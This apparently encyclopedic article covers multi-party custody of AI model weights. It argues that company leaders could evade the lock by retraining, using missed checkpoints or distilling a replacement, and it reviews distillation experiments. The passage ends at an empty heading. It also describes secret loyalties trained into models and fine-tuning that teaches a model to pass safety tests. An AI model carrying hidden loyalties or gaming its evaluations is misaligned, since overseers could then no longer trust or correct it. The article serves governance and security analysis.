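# Weight custody and the ability of AI company leaders to retrain or distill a replacement model

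## What weight custody is and what goes into making a model

Weight custody is an arrangement in which nobody can use or move an AI model's weights without the consent of several independent parties. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the trained model. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights and sometimes trillions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model as they please.

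AI companies already guard their weights against thieves. Weight custody would also restrict a company's leaders, the few people who can direct its computing power, staff and training plans. The worry is that these leaders might want a powerful model that follows only their instructions, and could get one using the computers and staff they already control. In the worst case, which the research group Forethought examined in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, they would use the model to seize power.

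### From data to checkpoints

A developer starts with data: web pages, books, computer code, licensed collections and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Staff filter this material, remove duplicates and split it into tokens, the fragments of words that a model handles as units (three English words make about four tokens). Researchers also choose an architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations that turns an input into an output, and fill it with random numbers, which are the model's first weights and produce nothing useful.

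The next step is the first large training run. A training run is one continuous job that produces or changes a model's weights. In this one, thousands of chips process the text for weeks or months. The model predicts the next token, and the training code measures the error and calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it. The code then makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in chips or in these operations, abbreviated FLOP.

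Chips fail during a training run that long, so the training code saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. A developer can resume from any checkpoint after a crash, or branch off from it to try something else. The last checkpoint from the first large run can continue text fluently but is unreliable at following instructions.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's skills and conduct. Staff give the model worked examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check, and train it to refuse certain requests. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Post-training matters for custody because it largely determines whose instructions the model follows. It also produces more checkpoints, so by the time a model is released, its developer may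 have dozens of earlier versions on disk. Access controls on the released version don't protect these earlier ones unless someone applies the controls to them too.

Making a model takes compute, data, algorithmic insights, and people. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that let a developer get more ability from the same compute and data. People are needed to fix training runs when they go wrong. Training doesn't use up any of these inputs. When the run ends, the chips are free for another job, the company still has the data and code on its disks, and the engineers know more than they did when they began.

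### A 3-of-5 lock

Custody proposals usually rely on a threshold scheme, which splits a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can use it together but fewer cannot. For example, the key might require any three of five holders: the chief executive, the head of security, a board member with no management role, an outside auditor and a public agency. The company encrypts the weights so that they are unreadable without the key, then splits the key under the scheme. The weight file, which can run to terabytes, stays whole in the data center.

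The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 7. The scheme picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², and gives each of five holders one point on it. At *x* = 1 to 5 the values are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three holders can work out the parabola and find the key where it crosses the axis. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at many different values. Real schemes use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key. Two holders who collude therefore can't recover the key, and if two die or resign, the other three still can.

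Requiring several keyholders to act together can make a leak much less likely. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with a security researcher at RAND, a US research organization. Nevo imagined 50 employees who can each read the weights, each of whom the company is 98% sure would never leak them. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or a little over a third, so a leak is more likely than not. If the company were equally sure of each of five keyholders, and three had to conspire to leak the weights, the chance of a leak would be about 1 in 13,000.

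That second figure assumes that the holders become corrupt independently of one another, but a chief executive can make that assumption false. The head of security in the example is an employee whom the chief executive can promote or dismiss, so leadership starts with something like two shares and needs one more. If another employee replaced the outside auditor, leadership would have three. The lock would still stop a thief or a junior engineer, but it would no longer restrain leadership, as it was meant to.

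A model cannot answer questions while its weights are encrypted, so serving customers requires decrypted weights on many machines all day. Because gathering the keyholders for every query would be impractical, they have to consent once to a defined use and rely on hardware to enforce its limits. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes a chip with a sealed area that runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed. The code decrypts the weights inside that area, computes an answer and releases only the answer. In a custody arrangement, the keyholders would release their shares to the sealed area only after checking which code it was about to run. RAND thought the technique promising but not ready for production on AI chips in mid-2024. The people whom custody is meant to restrain also control the building that houses the chips, and RAND noted that the versions then available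 did not protect against physical attack.

Once the model is running, the chief executive can query it through the same interface as everyone else, with the same filters and logs. Copying the file to another machine, or running it with the filters off, would require three consents. Further training should also require three, though this depends on how the custodians define "use". RAND suggested an interface through which trusted researchers could continue training a model without reading its weights. That is a sensible compromise for preventing theft, but it would do much less to constrain leadership, since the retrained model may behave quite differently from the one the custodians agreed to run.

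All of this applies only to closed models, which RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines as models that outsiders reach through controlled interfaces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no point in locking up one copy.

Even with honest custodians and sound hardware, locking a model's weights protects only one file. Thorough custodians would also lock the backups and earlier checkpoints, but they would still have no control over the chips, data, training code or staff.

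### Why the weights became the thing to lock

The case for concentrating on the weights comes mainly from RAND's 2024 report. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and chose the weights as the part of an AI system that most needed protecting, for two reasons.

One was cost, since every expensive input to a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training also drew on a rumored ten terabytes or more of data and many algorithmic improvements. Someone who steals the weights needs none of this. Running the model afterwards cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the price of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would also escape the company's safeguards.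 Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that the company's monitoring no longer applies once the model runs on someone else's machines, and that a little further training removes the model's refusals.

The other reason was practical. The weights are easier to guard than anything else on the list. An architecture fits in an engineer's head, and training data often comes from public sources. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry task force on AI security, made the same point about algorithmic secrets, which can be a couple of lines of code. Weights are bulky, and most people who work with a model never need to read them. RAND proposed exploiting the bulk by throttling the connection out of the server that holds them. At its example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave. (Thieves could shrink the file first,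 so RAND advised a wide margin.)

The argument is a good one, but it is about theft. RAND limited its scope to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and graded its five security levels by the attacker each could withstand, from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It pays close attention to insiders, mostly as employees who might be disgruntled, bribed or blackmailed. Senior executives appear mainly as people who protect the weights. At the third level, making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. In at least one exception, at the fourth level, staff should know how to go outside the company, for instance to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official.

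RAND also conceded that an attacker who cannot steal the weights could reproduce them, but said this would require all the same compute, data and algorithmic improvements. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang, and even for most governments, but an AI company's leaders already have all three.

### What companies have adopted

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have publicly adopted multi-party custody that binds its own leaders. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has come closest. In October 2024 it published plans to end standing access to its weights and to grant temporary access only after several people approve it. By May 2025 it had put two-party authorization in place as one of more than 100 security controls. Those controls were aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic's security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.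 Two people who work for the same company can check each other, but neither is independent of its chief executive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, goes further in what it recommends. It sets a threshold for AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. For developers past that threshold, it recommends controls or monitoring strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to such recommendations unilaterally. On its own, the company plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders, among other things. These logs might well expose a chief executive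 who was misusing a model, but they would not give anyone outside the company a key to withhold. Under the same policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve when the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

The recommendation is now a near-term matter. In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The version of the policy with the sentence about the CEO took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

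Other recent measures and proposals deal with powers related to weight custody. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board supposedly has the right to halt the release of a model. A committee with that right may still have no control over who runs the model inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for AI legislation. They include outside evaluators embedded in AI companies and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, but not weight custody.

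Suppose a company did adopt full weight custody. Most of the keyholders are outsiders whom leadership can neither hire nor dismiss, the sealed hardware works, and every checkpoint of the company's best model is locked. Leadership still decides what the chips do next, who works on it, and with what data. What have the custodians prevented if leadership still controls everything that went into making the model?

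## The argument that locked weights can be replaced

The objection to weight custody is that a company can replace a locked model, whereas nobody can recreate a lost private key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for cryptographers, held an election in which three trustees had to decrypt the votes together. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could read the result. The association still had its members and its voting system, and according to heise online's *WTF* it started a new election immediately.

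A locked model is more like the sealed votes than the key, because it can be replaced. The old votes stay sealed permanently, but the same people can vote again, and the new result will serve the same purpose even if it differs a little. Likewise, locking a model's weights constrains a company's leaders only to the extent that the inputs needed to train a replacement are scarce or controlled by someone else.

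For an AI company, the argument has four premises:

1. Weight custody covers the weights of particular models and leaves compute, data, training code and staff as they were.
2. Leadership can direct all of those inputs.
3. The inputs are enough to make a comparable model, meaning one close enough to the locked model in the abilities that matter.
4. Leadership can finish the comparable model before anyone stops them.

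If all four are true, determined leaders can ignore the lock.

The premise about coverage follows from the definition of weight custody. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism called model locking. Chips encrypt the weights during training, and an outside body holds the keys needed to run the model elsewhere, but researchers at the lab can still train and test it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore make a broader concession, that model locking restricts outsiders but does not stop misuse by the company that trained the model. They would pair it with limits that apply before any weights exist, such as caps on compute. The company in their example can misuse the locked model without needing a replacement. A 3-of-5 lock would close that gap, since its keyholders also control use inside the company, but it would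 not restrict the company's other chips.

Leaders may have less control over the inputs to a replacement model than an organization chart suggests. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that few checks on the chief executives of AI companies work in practice. But chief executives rely on other people to train models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes data collection, pretraining and post-training as an immense effort by many teams. Anyone on those teams could refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Davidson thought that if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would backfire.

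This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, a chief executive need not tell anyone what the model is for, and a request for a version with fewer refusals could pass as ordinary research. Second, the need for helpers may shrink. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), describes a chief executive who has replaced employees with loyal AI systems and uses those systems to build the next models without any human knowing. So the premise about control over staff is weakest now and will get stronger as AI does more of the work.

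The inputs that produced the locked model can in principle produce another. The dispute is over how long that would take and how good the result would be, both of which depend on leadership's starting point.

### Three routes to a comparable model

Leadership could train a replacement model from scratch by running the company's training code again on its stored data, perhaps with improvements its researchers have found since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier company budgets for such sums, and a second attempt can skip the experiments that failed the first time.

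The cost of matching a fixed level of ability also falls. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) puts the decline at about fourfold a year, due to better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $50 million to match a year later and $12.5 million a year after that. Locking a model's weights therefore becomes less of an obstacle to replacing it as the model ages. Leaders who need a model level with the current frontier don't get this saving, because the frontier also advances.

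A shorter route is to start from unlocked weights, such as an older checkpoint that the custodians missed or an open-weight model from another developer. The longest part of the training is then already done. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and remove its safety mechanisms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that they can do this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

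Running such a model still takes hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends 64 or more AI chips to run it. Getting that many chips is an obstacle for a small organization but not for a company that trains on thousands. Quality is the harder limit. Closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

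The remaining route is distillation, which trains a student model on the locked model's answers. Leadership can do this without access to the weights, because a locked model still answers questions. The company may also have stored millions of answers before the weights were locked. Custodians who want to close this route have to limit the model's outputs as well as access to its weights.

How good the replacement must be depends on what leadership wants it for. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about a few people controlling AI that surpasses top human experts at things like cyberattacks and military research, while everyone else has something weaker. A model a year behind the frontier might be no use for gaining that advantage, but it might be adequate for a leader who wants a tireless assistant that never refuses an order.

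### The successor problem

All three routes assume that leadership sets out to replace a locked model, but it may not need to, because AI companies train new models all the time. Suppose a company puts its best model under custody in January and finishes a better one in July. From July onward the lock protects the second-best model, even though leadership hasn't broken any rules, diverted any chips or asked engineers to do anything unusual.

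The obvious remedy is to put each model under custody from the start of training, so that the keyholders control even its first checkpoint. Model locking would work this way, because the chips would encrypt any weights that leave them. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the mechanism still needed one to five years of research.

Even custody from the start would control only who can use the successor, not what training has put into it. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Those models would then help build later ones and pass the loyalty on. Honest keyholders could unknowingly approve such a model for customers or the armed forces, and it would serve the chief executive without the chief executive needing their keys.

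The Forethought report recommends that a company take a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, store it in several safe places and check it regularly. The fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already present when it was taken. To find such a loyalty, auditors need the training data and code, so the report also recommends giving them access to both.

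Davidson and colleagues also warn that any fine-tuning could produce a model that no longer follows its original rules, and technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research. They suggest logging every fine-tuning job or testing each model afterward, but admit that the fine-tuning might train a model to pass the tests. Custodians who must approve each job would receive many requests, nearly all for innocent purposes.

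### Why a replaceable lock may still be worth having

Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most serious insider threat because executives may have or demand permissions that nobody else gets. They conclude that security must hold against even the most senior insiders, but concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend.

The report still recommends the safeguards because a leader could face obstacles in removing them. Some changes would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. If a safeguard takes up little of researchers' time, a leader also has no good excuse for dropping it. And many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not work for months to get it. In one of the report's examples, a leader starts to consider a coup only after learning from an unrestricted model that seizing power would best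 serve the leader's goals. If the leader had been unable to use that model alone, the idea might never have come up.

This is the best reply to the argument because it is compatible with the fact that determined leaders can get around the lock. It relies on the claim that most leaders don't start out determined to do so.

Custody can still delay and expose a determined leader. A leader who might otherwise only have to copy a file to misuse a model must instead carry out a training run, which occupies many chips for days or months and leaves records. Other staff may wonder why the chips are unavailable. Davidson told AXRP that monitoring large uses of compute would help to catch both human plots and AI systems acting on their own. The delay also gives a board, a regulator or a rival company time to act, but only if one of them is watching and the run looks unusual. A leader who waits for the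 successor model avoids this scrutiny, because training a successor is routine.

Custody can also preserve evidence. Davidson pointed out that someone might invent a better test for secret loyalties five years after a company trained one into a model. If the weights still existed, the test would expose the loyalty, so the company would want to keep the weights away from testers. That would be difficult if independent custodians held a sealed copy.

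Finally, locking the weights still stops thieves and junior employees, who don't control a data center where they could train a replacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the risk of theft is reason enough to lock them. That reason doesn't answer the argument that a company's leaders could replace locked weights.

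### Replacement time and response time

Security engineers can weigh delays of this kind using time-based security, an approach Schwartau developed. Under this approach, a system is secure only if its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction combined. Schwartau gives the example of a jewelry store whose window breaks at one blow and so provides no protection time. If the alarm takes one second to go off and the police take two minutes to arrive, the thieves have 121 seconds.

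For custody, the protection is the replacement time, *D*, which is how long leadership would need to obtain a comparable model once the weights are locked. Leadership will choose the quickest route, so:

*D* = the shortest of (training from scratch, building on unlocked weights, distillation)

Custody constrains leadership only if *D* is longer than the time overseers need to notice the attempt and respond to it.

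Suppose, using invented numbers, that training from scratch takes five months, building on an older checkpoint takes two months, and distillation takes three weeks. Overseers need six weeks, four to notice and two to respond. *D* is three weeks, which is less than six, so custody fails. If the custodians limit the locked model's outputs so tightly that distillation no longer works, *D* rises to two months, or nearly nine weeks, and custody holds with a margin of less than three weeks.

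Doubling the time needed to train a model from scratch would have achieved nothing in this example, because leadership was never going to train from scratch. Overseers who could do everything in under three weeks would have helped as much as closing off distillation. Even with distillation closed off, custody would fail if the overseers took ten weeks, or if leadership had secretly done the first month's work before anyone was watching. If a successor model is already in training for ordinary reasons, *D* is only the time left until that run finishes.

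Real overseers can be slow. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) reports detection times from a public database of security breaches. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents with exact figures, victims took an average of 198 days to discover the breach, and they discovered only about a third of the breaches within 60 days. If overseers were that slow, a replacement model that took two months to make would be finished before they noticed it about two-thirds of the time, and they would still need time to respond. These incidents occurred in or before 2016 and involved outsiders who were hiding. A large training run is harder to hide than an intruder, but leaders would not need to hide a run that looked like normal business.

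Detecting a forbidden training run is also useless if the custodian has no authority to stop it. Farhang and Grossklags open with a similar case. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own plane and told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before 8:00 on weekdays.

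### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar inequality for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* also gave goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

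| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. An AI company is in a similar position, since its data centers are running and it has just used its code to train a frontier model.

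The table also shows how much the starting point matters. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programs, calculated the minimum time for a site with 3,132 centrifuges to make fuel for five weapons. It would take 15 days starting from uranium enriched to 60%, about five months from 5%, and about 16 months from natural uranium. An old checkpoint is like partly enriched uranium because most of the work has already been done. For the same reason, the IAEA's full safeguards begin before uranium is bomb-grade, once it is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. This is a precedent for placing weights under custody early in training.

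The nuclear case is also a warning about response times. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable, partly because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was therefore puzzled that inspectors had a month to detect a diversion of metal. He thought both periods were far too short for diplomacy to work, or even for the agency to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Inspections were also less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member countries resisted.

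Model weights can't be accounted for in the way plutonium can. If eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, the accounts show a gap. Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, and distillation uses up nothing in the teacher model. There is also no fixed threshold for a replacement model, because whether it is "comparable" depends on its purpose. The conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary are the same as in the 2001 edition, but a fourfold annual fall in training costs would make any table of replacement times out of date within months.

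A company's purpose is also harder to infer than a state's. A state that secretly makes plutonium metal has few innocent explanations, but AI companies routinely train new models. Nuclear inspectors at least work under agreements that bind the state, while weight custodians would have only the powers that a contract or a law gave them.

Custodians could easily adapt the IAEA's acquisition path analysis, in which inspectors map every plausible way a state could obtain the material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to. Custodians would map each route to a comparable model, and a chief executive would have no reason to take this as an accusation.

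Such a map would still need numbers. Custodians cannot work out from theory how much ability a student model gains from a teacher's answers, how many people and chips a second training run needs, or whether a board that noticed such a run would dare to stop it. The example assumed that distillation was the quickest route. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is quick in practice and whether limits on a model's outputs can slow it down.

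## Experiments on copying a model by distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to turn a large, slow network into a small one that needed less computation to run. They thought a model's knowledge was the way it turns inputs into outputs, which a different set of weights can reproduce, and that researchers were too quick to identify that knowledge with the weights. If so, someone who can observe enough of a model's behavior can copy it without access to its weights. Later experiments have tested how much behavior is enough, and what kind.

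### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose only three words could complete "The cat slept on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.95, "sofa" 0.04 and "moon" 0.01. Ordinary training text contains only the word the writer chose, so if that word is "mat", a student learns only that "mat" was right. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns that "sofa" would have been a smaller mistake than "moon".

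Probabilities as small as 0.04 and 0.01 have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. They divide each raw score *z* by a temperature *T* before converting it:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A temperature of 1 gives the model's usual probabilities. A temperature of 3 changes the ones above to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, as *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) calculates for a three-way choice. The trainer softens the student's probabilities *q* in the same way, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

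loss = −*T*² × Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

Say the student's softened probabilities are 0.50 for "mat", 0.20 for "sofa" and 0.30 for "moon". The loss is 9 × (0.64 × 0.69 + 0.22 × 1.61 + 0.14 × 1.20), or about 8.7. It would be about 8.0 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The correction to each raw score is proportional to the difference between *q* and *p*, so training pushes "moon" down and "mat" up but hardly changes "sofa". (High temperatures shrink the corrections, and the factor *T*² makes up for that.)

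Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, the student, made 146. When the student also learned to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected its resulting bias against answering "3", the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits. Removing a subject from the training data therefore does not reliably prevent the student from learning it.

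### What each method needs from the locked model

A simpler method is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them token by token, as it would any other text. This doesn't require the teacher's output probabilities.

A third method, on-policy distillation, trains the student on its own attempts. In the procedure that *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes, the student continues a piece of text, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position of that continuation, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes. Stored teacher answers can't do that, because a student that makes a mistake soon reaches situations the teacher never encountered. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*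 (2026) identifies this problem in models trained on records of a teacher's work.

| Method | What the trainer needs from the teacher | Effect of locking the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for all tokens, or for the likeliest few | Blocked if the sealed hardware releases only text |
| Training on answers | Written answers, new or stored | Still open |
| Grading the student's attempts | Probabilities for text the student wrote | Blocked if the sealed hardware releases only text |

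None of the methods requires reading the teacher's weights. Companies usually have the teacher's probabilities anyway because they run the teacher themselves. For example, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B got its reasoning ability from a sibling with 235 billion weights, partly through the sibling's answers and partly through on-policy distillation. Alibaba gave Qwen3-8B no reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good answers.

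Custodians can therefore block two of the methods by restricting what the sealed hardware releases. A model that releases only text could still grade a student model's answers in words, but a grade for a whole answer conveys much less information than a probability for every token. Training on written answers remains possible as long as the model is useful to anyone, so the experiments on that method matter most for custody.

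### Copying style and copying skill

Early results were discouraging for would-be copiers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of material, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitation models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and raters without expertise missed their errors.

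Two further results from the same study have held up well. First, using a larger base model steadily improved the student, while training on more ChatGPT answers barely helped. Second, copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked far better than copying it broadly. Training on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia brought a student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions, while training on 100,000 general answers had brought no improvement on them.

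By 2025 the base models were much stronger, and some teacher models wrote out their reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company also released several smaller students, which it made by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 difficult questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reason through each one, and trained on only 1,000 of the resulting examples, selected for quality, difficulty and variety. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

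| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where s1 started | – | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1, with forced extra reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1 | – | 60.0% | not tested |
| R1's student of the same size | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 | – | 79.8% | 71.5% |

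The mathematics test has only 30 problems, of which s1 solved 17 and its teacher solved 18. s1 solved 15 without a technique that makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. R1's student scored more than nine points below R1 on the science questions, perhaps because those questions depend more on knowledge that a few hundred thousand worked solutions don't contain.

The s1 examples can't have taught much mathematics, since a grader judged only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions correct. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the best 1,000, although training on 1,000 chosen at random was much worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. If so, s1 is weak evidence that a few answers can transfer a frontier model's abilities, and much better evidence that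 a strong base model needs little training to use abilities it already has.

A strong base model may be able to learn to reason without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained R1's precursor by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding its large base model for correct answers, and accuracy on the same mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning is better for smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that its distilled students beat small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite for one leading reinforcement-learning recipe. A 32-billion-weight Qwen base model trained with that recipe averaged 93.6% on reasoning tests, against 91.4% for R1's student built on the same base.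 Another reinforcement-learning recipe, probably hampered by questions that were too easy, reached only 85.1%.

A frontier company's leaders would have good training recipes and people who know how to use them. Blocking distillation might therefore not set them back much on reasoning skills that a program can check.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

All of these students began as finished or nearly finished models. Leadership might instead try to train a replacement from random weights by distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, compared this approach with ordinary pretraining. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, and the longest runs used 512 billion tokens. The students were trained to match the teacher's full probabilities, and a temperature of 1 worked best. The researchers used these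 runs to fit a formula that estimates how well a student will predict text, given its size, the amount of data and the quality of its teacher. The estimates were accurate to within about 1%.

Distillation used compute more efficiently than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed, or had other uses that justified training it, and the compute spent on the student stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training did as well or better. A company with a locked model already has a teacher, so whether distillation is more efficient depends on whether the student's compute stays below the threshold.

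The teacher also has to process every token the student trains on, which takes roughly two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training the student. If the two models are the same size, distillation takes about a third more computation per token than ordinary training, so it saves computation only if the student needs correspondingly fewer tokens. This may be worthwhile for a company that wants a small, cheap model, but it is much less attractive to leaders who want one as large as the model they have lost.

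A student model got worse when its teacher improved past some point, because it could no longer match the teacher's predictions. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It suggests that a weak student might gain little from a frontier teacher, although the experiments used models far below frontier size and measured text prediction rather than useful work.

### Students on long tasks

A replacement for a frontier model would have to carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested student models on two benchmarks of such tasks. In AppWorld, a model has to operate everyday applications for a user, and in SWE-bench Verified, it has to fix real problems in software projects. One of the teachers was GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning from users, so the students learned from its actions, with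 or without the short summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI provides.

For AppWorld, the researchers recorded three attempts by the teacher at each of 90 practice tasks. For SWE-bench they recorded eight attempts at each of 500 tasks from other software projects and kept the 2,970 that succeeded. The best results came from a student with 32 billion weights:

| Model | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
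|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| Trained on the teacher's actions | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Trained on actions and summaries | 59.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.3% | 88.2% |

The student closed about 61% of the gap on AppWorld from 270 recorded attempts, and about 36% on SWE-bench from roughly ten times as many. It was also much less reliable than its teacher. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios. The student completed every task in 33.9% of scenarios, compared with 82.1% for the teacher.

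Hiding the reasoning gave little protection against copying. Kopiczko and colleagues used an open-weight teacher whose full reasoning they could read. Their 32-billion-weight student scored 27.8% on AppWorld after training on the full reasoning and 29.8% after training on short summaries, a difference too small to mean much. The same student reached 59.1% with the stronger closed teacher, so there was no sign of a capacity gap, where a student learns less from a teacher that is too far ahead of it. Custodians who released the model's actions but not its reasoning would still give away most of what this kind of student can use.

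*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) suggests that students may still copy habits more readily than methods. It compared a 32-billion-weight coding model with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all the teacher's types of action, but shared only about a fifth of the teacher's more specific patterns of tool use. The share was almost the same whether the student succeeded (20.4%) or failed (19.3%), so closer imitation did little to explain success.

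### Traits that pass through unrelated data

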